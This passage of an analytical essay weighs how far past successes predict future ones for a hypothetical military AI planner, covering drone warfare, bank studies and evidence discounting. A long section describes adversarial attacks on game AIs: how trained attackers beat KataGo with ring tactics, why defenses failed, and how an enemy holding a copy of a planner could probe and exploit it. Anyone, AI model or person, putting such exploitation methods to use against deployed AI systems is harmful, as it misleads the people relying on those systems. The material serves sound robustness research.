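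Biddle could cite those small groups as evidence for his own view, since armies have been spreading out under fire for more than a century. But his combined-arms methods also need tanks, infantry and engineers to arrive at the same place at the same time for a breakthrough. If drones have made that impossible, troops are now so dispersed that they cannot mount the combined attacks that dispersal was supposed to protect. Kasapoğlu similarly writes that the model of massing forces at a decisive time and place no longer fits this kind of fighting.

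Cheap precision weapons have also weakened one of Biddle's arguments. He wrote that two soldiers in a foxhole were fairly safe even if a drone had spotted them, because nobody would fire a $100,000 guided shell at them. Attack drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and operators in Ukraine regularly use them to chase single soldiers. By Zagorodnyuk's count, Ukraine made 4 million drones in 2025.

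Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay also used to call drones a revolution, but they have changed their minds. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they borrow an argument about medieval cavalry from the historian Jeremy Black. In his account, knights dominated European battlefields mostly because nobody could afford to drill large bodies of infantry after the Roman state collapsed. When the Swiss trained disciplined pikemen, infantry started beating cavalry again without any new technology. Salinas and LeVay argue that drones are likewise doing well because Russia can neither maneuver nor control the air, and that a better army would drive off the drone operators before they could set up.

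Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, describes the same conditions in Foreign Affairs. Both armies lost so many armored and elite units early in the war that neither has managed large-scale combined-arms maneuver since mid-2023. They have had to rely on small groups of infantry probing through minefields, which suits cheap drones very well.

This explanation is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any army that loses to drones was bad at maneuver. Salinas and LeVay do name an event that would test it, a battle in which two large moving forces meet before either has dug in, but no such battle has been fought with large numbers of drones.

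The closest thing to a test so far is Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. About ten Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy and put two NATO battalions out of action, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Exercises differ from war, and NATO could not bomb the operators, but the result still counts against the idea that competent Western units would find drones a mere nuisance. It also shows a skill carrying over, since the operators had learned to fight Russians and were immediately effective against a different army.

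American pilots' skill at attacking carried over to the 2026 air campaign against Iran, but control of the air did not protect American bases as well as it had in earlier wars. Paul Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes US aircraft dominating the sky by traditional means. Meanwhile, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft.

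Others think the real break may come from AI. In *Evolution Not Revolution* (February 2024), the Washington think tank CNAS called the change brought by drones evolutionary, partly because people still piloted most of them and they were not broadly networked. Mandle (2025) agreed almost two years later but thought full autonomy might make drones revolutionary. Even Zagorodnyuk advises caution about full autonomy, because fully autonomous weapons have often disappointed on the battlefield and human pilots still do most of the thinking.

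The dispute that matters for judging a strategist is about large-scale maneuver, the skill in which Western armies have invested most. Both sides agree that soldiers must still hide and armies must keep adapting. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, James Andreasen (2026) warns the US Army against assuming that its own way of fighting makes Ukraine's experience irrelevant. He formed this view while living in Kyiv and watching how Ukrainians used drones. Nobody has tested a first-rate maneuver army against a drone-saturated defense, so a commander should treat success in maneuver before about 2023 as useful but uncertain evidence.

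### What Russia took from Syria to Ukraine

Russia intervened in Syria's civil war in 2015, mainly with aircraft, and many of its officers gained combat experience there. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, some of what its gunners had learned in Syria was useful, but the invasion plan failed within weeks.

The method that carried over best is shock-fire, which Russian writers described in 2018. According to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, the Russians use drones, tanks and guns to provoke enemy artillery into firing. Radar that tracks shells in flight then locates the enemy guns, a drone confirms the position, and Russian guns fire back. The cycle takes three minutes at best, but it can take thirty. Three minutes is close to the physical limit, because a shell takes 75 seconds to reach a target 25 kilometers away. Ukrainian artillery officers told RUSI that this fire was very fast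 and accurate when the Russians combined radar with drones.

The Russians developed the method in the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine as well as in Syria, so some of its success may come from practice against the same opponent rather than from skills that carried over.

Another part of Russia's artillery plan did much worse. Before the war, Russian planners expected to destroy enemy guns with Krasnopol, a shell that homes in on a laser spot. Somebody has to point the laser, but many forward observers preferred to stay back and fly drones. Low cloud and uneven terrain also made the shell less accurate. The Ukrainians spread their howitzers out singly and hid them among trees, so the Russians turned to Lancet, a small drone that circles and then dives onto its target. Lancet often did too little damage. One Ukrainian officer said he had seen his gun reported destroyed online several times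 while it was still working.

The oldest knowledge in Russian gunnery held up best. Soviet tables specified that 12 howitzers needed 600 shells to deal with infantry spread over 33 hectares, and that all the shells should land within 15 minutes. That is 50 shells per gun, or a little over three a minute. These requirements still hold, and Russian military writers say their units had to relearn them in this war. But commanders now have fewer ways to meet them, because the tables assume that 12 guns can fire at the same target. If commanders keep all but four guns out of range for fear of drones and enemy artillery, each of the four would have to fire ten shells a minute for 15 minutes, which would overheat the barrels.

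The plan to seize Kyiv in February 2022 failed for more basic reasons. According to Salinas and LeVay, Russian units outran their supplies, infantry didn't protect the tanks, and aircraft didn't closely support the advance or suppress Ukrainian air defenses. Airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport near the capital, but Russia never effectively coordinated them with the ground forces and supplies meant to follow.

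Crimea looks like a closer model for Russia's plan to take Kyiv than Syria does. There is little direct evidence that the planners copied anything from Syria. Russia took Crimea in 2014 quickly and with very few losses, but Salinas and LeVay point out that it faced a paralyzed state and never had to keep a large force moving under fire. A plan that expected the government in Kyiv to collapse makes much more sense if the planners had Crimea in mind.

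The war in Syria probably gave Russian commanders little warning of their army's weaknesses. The rebels had no air force and few serious air defenses, and Syrian and Iranian-backed troops did most of the fighting on the ground. A Russian commander could succeed there for years without finding out whether Russia could supply several armored columns at once. Israel's victory in 1967 had similarly left its commanders with little knowledge of how their forces would cope with missiles.

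Russia also tried to carry a commander's record over to a new war. In April 2022, according to Western officials, it gave overall command in Ukraine to General Aleksandr Dvornikov, who had led its first campaign in Syria. Within about two months, there were reports that he had been replaced. That is too short a time to show much about him, but it suggests the Kremlin had hoped his record would carry over faster than it did.

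### The Bayraktar TB2

The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish drone about the size of a light aircraft that can stay in the air for a day and drop small laser-guided bombs. It became famous in the autumn of 2020, when Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh. TB2s and Israeli-made attack drones destroyed many tanks, guns and air defense vehicles. Many of the Armenian air defenses were old Soviet designs that were poor at detecting small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijan also flew converted biplanes over the front as bait, so that crews who fired at them gave away their positions.

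A prediction from this that the TB2 would do well against Russia would have been right for a few months. In the first weeks of the invasion, Ukrainian TB2s hit convoys and even air defense vehicles on the roads to Kyiv. Once the front settled, the Russians organized air defenses and jammers along it, and the drones could no longer fly near it safely. Ukraine then used them mostly to observe from a distance.

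The TB2 had hardly changed, and the Russians already owned missiles that could shoot it down when the war began. But in the first weeks their air defense units were on the move, scattered and badly coordinated, and the TB2's early success in Ukraine largely reflected that disorder.

The TB2's record looked even better because of how people learned about it. The drone films its own strikes, so a successful attack produces a dramatic video that a defense ministry can publish the same day. A mission that turns back, or ends when a missile hits the drone, usually produces no such video. Viewers in 2020 and 2022 saw the successes without knowing how many missions had been flown.

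Expensive drones in general have since struggled against armies with working air defenses. In *Are Expensive Drones Numbered?*, Miller (2026) uses losses in Ukraine, Yemen and Iran to argue that defended airspace favors cheaper drones that an army can afford to lose. Azerbaijan's methods have remained useful longer than the TB2 itself. Forces in Ukraine still use drones to find targets and decoys to exhaust the other side's defenses, but with machines that cost a small fraction as much.

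### What a study of Illinois banks adds

Two military cases can't show how often experience carries over, and there are too few wars to measure it reliably. Researchers have far more companies to study. William Barnett and Morten Hansen used the Red Queen idea to study Illinois banks from 1900 to 1993.

In one theory, a bank and its rivals keep pushing each other to improve. A bank that has been through many rounds of this should be hard to beat, unless what it learned no longer applies.

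Barnett and Hansen tested this by estimating how a bank's risk of failing depended on the competition it had lived through, separating recent competition from competition long ago. Recent experience lowered that risk, while experience from the distant past raised it.

The second result is surprising, since one might expect old experience only to lose its value. Barnett and Hansen explain it with a competency trap, in which an organization keeps using an old method because it is so good at it. Suppose a bank earns 10 a year from a method it has practiced for decades. A new method would earn 6 in its first year and 15 after three years of practice. If the bank tries the new method for one year, it will drop it and keep earning 10. A younger bank that is equally bad at both methods has no reason to prefer the old one.

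Banks also did worse if they had faced many different cohorts of rivals, meaning groups that entered the competition at different times. A change that helps against one group can be useless or harmful against another, and every change uses resources. In a later study of the thousands of banks that operated in Illinois over the same period, some banks that had been through this kind of competition grew quickly and kept newcomers out. Banks that had faced widely varying competitors grew more slowly and attracted more new entrants.

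Barnett and Elizabeth Pontikes also used the history of the US computer industry to study why successful organizations often move in a new direction and then fail. Firms that had survived a lot of competition were well adapted to their existing market, which made entering a new one especially dangerous. Yet their managers were especially inclined to try, because they took past success as a sign that the firm could handle change.

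Barnett and Pontikes describe winners who attempt something new because they have won, which is a different mistake from that of the proverbial generals, who repeat what worked, as Israel did after 1967. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine may be an example. Russia had won in Georgia in 2008, although its own reviews afterwards found poor coordination and outdated communications. It then took Crimea and kept its ally in power in Syria. After these small wars, it attempted a much larger one. This sequence fits Barnett and Pontikes's account, but no study has shown that the earlier victories caused the decision to invade.

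The direction of the bank results probably applies to armies, but the sizes can't be applied because armies and banks differ in several ways. Banks compete every day, while an army may go twenty years without fighting, so most of its "recent experience" is training. A weak bank closes, but a state usually rebuilds a beaten army, sometimes with better ideas, as Egypt did. Banks also fail for reasons unrelated to anything they learned, and many American banks failed in the Depression. A bank's rivals mostly want its customers and have little reason to study its habits and set traps for it. An enemy has good reason to do both, so old experience may be more dangerous in war than in banking.

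A mixture of opponents seems to cause trouble for armies too. Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006, after it had shifted toward counterterrorism, look much like those of a bank facing a new cohort. Victories over five very different enemies may therefore justify less extra trust in a general than they seem to. They do show that the general can cope with change, but part of what worked against each enemy was probably wrong for the next.

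### What seems to last, and what fades first

The list below ranks skills from most to least durable. The order is a judgment, because nobody has measured these skills on a common scale.

1. Logistics probably lasts longest. How much fuel and ammunition an army needs follows from distances, weights and rates of fire, and an opponent can't change those relationships. The Russian failure outside Kyiv is evidence that supply still decides campaigns. It is an inference that someone who managed it well in one war will do so in the next. Particular methods do go out of date, since drones now hunt supply trucks 30 to 300 kilometers behind the front.

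2. Ways of learning come next. There is evidence that they matter in very different wars, from the Israeli tank crews who changed their tactics within days in 1973 to the drone teams in Ukraine. In SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025), a report from an American technology policy group, one recommendation is to study how the Ukrainian and Russian forces "learned how to learn." Whether an army that learned quickly once will do it again is an inference, and Barnett and Pontikes give a reason to doubt it, because successful organizations overrate their ability to change.

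3. Judging political will is a skill that strategists will always need, and CSIS's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025) likewise concludes that some aspects of war have changed very little. But there is evidence that a single judgment ages badly. Russia's leaders were right about Ukraine's weakness in 2014 and wrong in 2022. That some people are reliably good at such judgments is an inference.

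4. Spreading out, hiding and using cover have over a century of evidence behind them, and both sides of the drone argument accept that they still work. Soldiers need to do much more of it than before.

5. Large combined-arms attacks have good evidence behind them from 1917 to 2022. Whether the skill still pays against a defense full of drones is an open question.

6. Methods of finding and hitting targets, such as shock-fire, can survive a change of opponent and last for several years. The evidence is essentially one case, and the Krasnopol shell counts against it.

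7. Skill with a particular weapon fades within months or a few years. The TB2 is good evidence for this, and so are the guided shells and radars whose decline people measured.

8. Knowledge of an enemy's current habits fades first. German submarine crews switched to surfacing at night within about three months of the first British patrols over the Bay of Biscay. It is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the same holds for truck routes in the AI planner's war.

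Evidence is scarcest for the skills near the top of the list. In the war on Iran, American forces got thousands of results on hitting targets, but only one on whether the bombing would achieve its political aims. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, the bombing neither toppled the Iranian government nor secured the country's enriched uranium. The AI planner's 18 successes include no result of this kind, because the commander chose every aim.

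## What happens when an opponent prepares specially against a strong AI?

An enemy can study an AI strategist's habits and prepare against them. Games are the best place to see how well this works, because researchers can set a strong AI against an opponent that has practiced only to beat it and count the results over thousands of rounds.

Game theorists measure the danger as exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best prepared against it. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to show how this works. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose Anna plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Her first opponent, Ben, likes scissors. He plays it half the time and splits the rest evenly. Anna's rock earns her 0.25 a round on average against Ben, because it beats his scissors half the time and loses to his paper a quarter of the time.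 Her paper loses 0.25 and her scissors break even. Her overall average is

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.0625

or about 0.06 a round. After 1,000 rounds she is about 62 ahead, which is a respectable record.

Then Anna meets Cara, who always plays paper. Half of Anna's moves lose and a quarter win, so she loses an average of 0.25 a round. No opponent could do better against her, so her exploitability is 0.25. It was also 0.25 when she played Ben, but her results against him didn't show it. Cara could find the weakness just by counting Anna's moves. In 50 rounds Anna plays rock about 25 times, while a player who mixed the three moves evenly would play it about 17 times.

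For larger games, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition:

e(π) = (1/N) × Σ [ max u_i(π'_i, π_−i) − u_i(π) ]

Here N is the number of players, π is the set of strategies they are using, and u_i is player i's average payoff. The bracket is what player i would gain by switching to the best reply while the others keep their strategies. If two people both play like Anna, each averages zero and could get 0.25 by switching to paper, so e is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.25. e is zero only when nobody can gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The paper uses this measure because brittle programs can do well in tests against fixed opponents by exploiting one opponent's peculiar mistakes, while being easy to exploit themselves.

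A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, so Cara would gain nothing by always playing paper. But this player also gains nothing from Ben, who plays scissors too often. Poker programmers face the same choice between guarding against exploitation and exploiting weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker AI that learns to take more money from weak players. It also reports that in a miniature version of the game, an opponent could win at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the standard opening bet) per hand from a player near equilibrium.

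### A fourth move

Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Against someone who always plays the well, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often wins a third of the rounds and loses two-thirds, so she loses an average of a third of a point per round.

Exploitability depends on which moves are available, and hers was zero in a game with three moves. She can now be exploited even though she hasn't picked up a bad habit, and her opponent doesn't need to know anything about her. She could not have discovered this weakness by playing the old game, no matter how many rounds she played or how clever her opponent was.

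Cara is an opponent who adapts, while the well is a technology that changes the game. Cara could have played paper from the first round, and she loses her advantage as soon as Anna goes back to equal thirds. The well player keeps an advantage until the other side starts using the well too. The well does everything rock does and also beats rock, so nobody should play rock any more, and the new safe mixture is equal thirds of paper, scissors and well.

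In the AI planner's war, moving the trucks at night is like Cara's paper, and the fiber-optic drone is more like the well. Being less predictable would help the planner against the night moves but would do little against the drone.

The guarantee that comes with zero exploitability also requires two players with exactly opposed interests, and real wars usually involve more parties. Russia's drone operators lost Starlink because of an American company's decision, which no balanced strategy against Ukraine would have prevented.

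### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go has far too many positions for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly, but researchers can train an attacker and see how well it does. The AI is at least as exploitable as the attacker's results show, and a better attacker might succeed where this one fails.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, prepared specially against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it looks ahead before each move. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

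The attacker started out knowing nothing. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query the copy for how it would play in any position, but it couldn't see the copy's weights. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved, because an attacker that loses every game has little to learn from.

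Training the researchers' first attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early under the scoring rules that Go programs use. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using just under 14 percent of KataGo's computing power. The new attacker found a quite different method. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game and detects the danger too late, often one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo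 at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which takes a powerful home computer more than an hour per move, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker is also so weak at Go that amateurs beat it easily. In the small game, Cara is vulnerable to a weak player too, since anyone who always plays scissors takes a full point a round from her. Such an attacker would have a very poor record against the general public, so a commander who judged opponents by their records would see no reason to worry about it.

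People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

By then KataGo had been in public use for about three years, and professionals and enthusiasts had constantly played it and used it to analyze games. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo had an excellent record, but against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

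### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with a ring under attack. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even when that version searched only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50 percent more training, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

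Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go AI. The first continued the KataGo developers' own approach with more positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

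All three failed against new attackers, as these results show. The figure for the December 2023 version's losses at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Version under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, practice on rings | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
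| KataGo December 2023, more practice | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, still more practice | Attacker that makes bigger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

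Another attack, which did not involve rings, got the December 2023 version to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules against repeating the board then kept KataGo from taking a stone back. The attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

After each round of the arms race, KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had already met, given a little search, so its record against past attackers kept improving. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still beat it 81 percent of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent as much computing power as KataGo. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo seems to have learned particular rings, whereas a human beginner who understands one can deal with them all.

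The defenses did make attacks require more computing, and the same new attacker won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. But the defenses couldn't stop the next attack in advance.

The researchers suspect that self-play is part of the problem. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots, so its games rarely expose those blind spots. The vision transformer, which was trained through self-play, lost 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never practiced against it.

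### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In April 2019, before the Go attacks, an AI called OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI then let anybody play against the AI online for a few days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games.

Thousands of strangers played Dota against a fixed version of OpenAI Five, but most teams played it only a few times and had no copy to practice against at home. Even so, 29 teams found a way to beat it. The games also allowed only 17 of Dota's more than 100 characters, so the AI's record doesn't show how it would have handled the others.

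In December 2018 a professional called MaNa lost five games in a row to AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for the war game StarCraft II. In January 2019 he beat a newer version in a live match. He kept threatening its base with a few troops in a transport, and each time the AI turned its army around to deal with them. Later that year DeepMind entered improved versions on the public European ladder, where they ranked above 99.8 percent of players. DeepMind entered them anonymously so that opponents could not prepare for them. The ranking is therefore a fair measure of ordinary play, but a poor measure of how the AI would do against an opponent who could prepare for it, as MaNa could.

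DeepMind prepared AlphaStar for hostile opponents by training it in a league that included "exploiters," programs meant to find weaknesses in the main programs (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*).

### Strong AIs and determined humans in 2025 and 2026

Straka and colleagues trained an AI to play Generals.io without using a league. In this online game, two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory. The AI learned by playing against the current version of itself for seven days on four graphics processors. The researchers then put one unchanged version on the public ladder for two months, where it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games.

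The strongest evidence is its record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever and who lost 189 of their 256 games. That's a lot of practice for a human, and it didn't produce anything like Pelrine's results in Go. But the total doesn't show whether Mithraaaa was doing better by the end, and the paper reports no attempt to train an attacker. The training code is now public, so somebody else could try.

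A human champion had better conditions for preparing against Ataraxos, an AI for the board game Stratego. Each player in Stratego hides the identity of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, and DeepMind's earlier program had not reached the level of the top humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars and tested it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and plan, told him the AI would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

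Part of the explanation is probably that opponents can exploit predictable play in Stratego, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ataraxos chooses its starting arrangement and its moves at random, with probabilities it has learned. During training, the researchers gradually reduced the reward for this randomness and found that reducing it too quickly often left the program easy to exploit. In Go, both players can see the whole board, so self-play puts much less pressure on a program to vary its moves.

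Playing twenty games against a champion is still a different test from facing a machine that practices for months. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) is closer to the Go method. It covers Solly, an AI for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and the attackers its makers trained against frozen copies of it. In a small three-player version, the attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against Solly's more advanced versions. The paper calls this a lower bound, since a better attacker might win more. Finding weak spots may also get easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that needs no trained attacker to search for situations that an AI handles badly.

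In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, unexpectedly beat KataGo 2–1. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth around 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. But professionals had usually lost heavily to KataGo on those terms, and Shin lost the first game badly too. In the second game, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose a long standard opening that used up much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by four and a half points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he avoided fights and protected his territory in the deciding game, which he won by eleven and a half points.

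Neither report mentions a ring or any other trick. Shin seems to have played sound Go in the kind of game that suited him, much as the allies of 1813 chose which battles to fight against Napoleon. Three games is a small sample, and KataGo would probably have won an even match. But the match does show that KataGo's record against other professionals with the same handicap was a poor forecast once one of them had worked out how to use the advantage.

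KataGo's website announced a very strong new model in April 2026, and no one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against it. Given the results since 2022, a determined attempt would probably find a weakness, but it might take far more resources than the first attempt did.

### Language models in an unfamiliar war game

A military planner in 2026 is more likely to use a large language model than a program that has played one game millions of times. Unlike such a program, a language model can at least attempt a game nobody trained it for. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested how well language models do this. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, played 54 matches of a small war game that Ricci had designed and whose program he kept private. Each match used a new random map, and the opponent varied.

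The players build mines, tanks and aircraft on a 13-by-7 grid and can't see what the enemy is doing out of range. They can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by saving enough uranium to launch a nuclear bomb. They can also exchange messages, agree to a ceasefire or demand surrender. A model keeps no memory between matches or even between turns. Each turn it receives only a description of the board, the results of its last turn and the record of messages.

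The models handled the rules and wrote inventive messages, but they almost never reached an agreement. They also made many illegal moves, about 58 percent of which came from errors about what was on the board or visible to them, such as giving orders about a hidden square.

Their strategies were very similar. A nuclear launch decided about 85 percent of the matches, or 78 percent if we leave out early versions of the game in which tanks needed twice as many hits to destroy a base. The few tank victories came sooner, after 12.3 turns on average compared with 18.9 for nuclear victories. An opponent who expected the model to save uranium for 19 turns could skip the bomb and send tanks at once. Nobody has tested this. The tank victories may have come against weak opponents, and a model might notice the tanks in time and change its plan. Still, Cara would look for a habit this strong.

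Ricci has too few matches to rank the models. Each played between 3 and 15, they faced different opponents, and the instructions accidentally included two tips, to scout early and to push tanks forward. He treats the ranking as only a rough indication.

Because the models have no memory between matches, the test measures how they do against an opponent who hasn't studied them, not how they would do in a tenth match against one who had saved the records of the first nine. The army's AI planner is in a similar position unless its human users notice what the enemy has learned about it and tell it.

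### How much practice would a wartime enemy get?

Preparing specially against an AI planner is harder in war than it was in Go. The attackers in Go had a frozen copy of KataGo, could ask it about any position, and knew the rules exactly. They practiced for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. An enemy in war sees one operation at a time, doesn't know what the planner was told, and can't replay a battle to see what would have happened otherwise. The enemy also loses lives and equipment in each failed experiment.

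KataGo's history supports this. Thousands of people played it for about three years without finding the ring attack, until a program with a copy of KataGo to train against found it.

In the example, the enemy has seen just 20 operations. Suppose it has three supply roads and the planner, like Anna, strikes the main one half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The enemy would see about 10 strikes on the main road. A planner that chose among the roads at random with equal odds would hit the main one at least 10 of 20 times about 9 percent of the time, so the pattern suggests a preference but is far from conclusive. The enemy might still move air defenses to the main road, because doing so takes little effort and the guess is probably right.

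Suppose the army gives the same planning software to 20 headquarters, so that the enemy sees 400 operations instead of 20. If the habit is the same everywhere, about 200 will hit the main road, while a planner with no preference would average 133 and very rarely exceed 160. Copying a successful AI therefore speeds up the enemy's learning, and one good counter works against all 20 headquarters. Armies have had similar problems with doctrine, but human commanders who learn the same doctrine still differ more than copies of one program do.

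This reply loses most of its force if the enemy gets a copy of the planner. The enemy could then give it invented intelligence 1,000 times and measure its preferences to within about three percentage points, without firing a shot. It could also search for its own version of the ring, an arrangement of trucks and decoys that the planner reliably misreads. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a copy has this kind of access, including customers of a commercial product. If a military tool uses a public or commercially available language model, the enemy may be able to rent or download much the same thing, though it would lack the army's own data and instructions.

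Practicing against a related system helps less than practicing against the system itself. The Go attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. But once people understood the idea, they could use it against several programs, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was running at 100,000 visits a move. An enemy that practices on a different model from the one it will face may therefore still learn a trick that its officers can adapt by hand.

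Someone who steals an old copy of an AI could also learn weaknesses that newer versions no longer have. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained on an early version of KataGo did badly against later ones. But the ring attack still worked after several rounds of retraining, so it would be unwise to rely on an update to make a stolen copy useless.

The enemy would still have to practice in a simulation of the war, and nobody can simulate a war as accurately as a game of Go. The planner's makers need an accurate simulation too. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself before it met Niemeijer, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. An army that can't simulate the war well enough to train an attacker probably can't train a planner to be hard to exploit either. Rough simulations can still help both sides a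 little. In the simplified battles of Vidra and colleagues, one side found better replies to a fixed plan.

An enemy with a copy of the planner would have good reason to hide that it had one. If it found a trick in month 10, it could let the planner keep succeeding against minor targets and save the trick for month 21, when a major offensive depended on the plan. Some of the planner's 18 successes in 20 would then be ones the enemy had allowed, and its record would look good until the enemy used the trick.

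## How much should an old success count?

The commander in the example has twenty results of different ages and wants to estimate the chance that the plan for month 21 will work. The overall success rate, 18 out of 20, treats an operation from month 1 as just as informative as one from last month. Ignoring everything older than a year would fix that, but a result would then lose all its value as soon as it passed the cutoff. The usual compromise is to count each result less as it ages.

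The half-life of evidence is the time after which a past result should count half as much as a fresh one. If H is the half-life and a is the age of the result, its weight is

w = (1/2)^(a/H)

Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, use this formula to weight old matches when estimating a team's current strength. With a half-life of 3 months, the operation in month 20 gets a weight of 1, the one in month 17 gets 0.5, and the one in month 2 gets 1/64, because 18 months is six half-lives. With a half-life of 24 months, the operation in month 2 still gets 0.59.

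The sum of the weights is the number of fresh results the record is worth. With a 3-month half-life, the twenty weights are 1, 0.79, 0.63, 0.5 and so on, and they add up to 4.8. If the front then goes quiet for a year and the planner plans nothing, four half-lives pass and the 4.8 falls to a sixteenth of itself, or 0.3. With a 24-month half-life, the record is worth 15.4 fresh results at first and 10.9 after the quiet year.

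To turn this into a chance of success, the commander needs a starting point. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before any results come in. The estimate is then

(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

where S is the total weight of the successes and F the total weight of the failures. It works as if the planner had begun with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Without any discounting, 18 successes and 2 failures give 19/22, or 86 percent. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) uses the same arithmetic in a program that has to keep choosing among options whose success rates drift. The program multiplies both totals by a fixed fraction at every step before adding the newest result. For a 3-month half-life and monthly results, that fraction is 0.79.

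Suppose the two failures were spread evenly, so that successes make up 90 percent of the weight. With a 3-month half-life, S is 4.32 and F is 0.48, which gives 5.32/6.8, or 78 percent. After the quiet year S is 0.27 and F is 0.03, and the estimate falls to 1.27/2.3, or 55 percent. Other half-lives give this:

| Half-life | Worth in fresh results, month 20 | Estimated success | Worth after a quiet year | Estimated success |
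|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 70% | almost 0 | 50% |
| 3 months | 4.8 | 78% | 0.3 | 55% |
| 6 months | 8.3 | 82% | 2.1 | 70% |
| 12 months | 12.2 | 84% | 6.1 | 80% |
| 24 months | 15.4 | 85% | 10.9 | 84% |
| 5 years | 18.0 | 86% | 15.6 | 85% |
| No aging | 20 | 86% | 20 | 86% |

The half-life makes fairly little difference in month 20 unless it is very short, because the planner has been working every month. It makes a very large difference after the quiet year.

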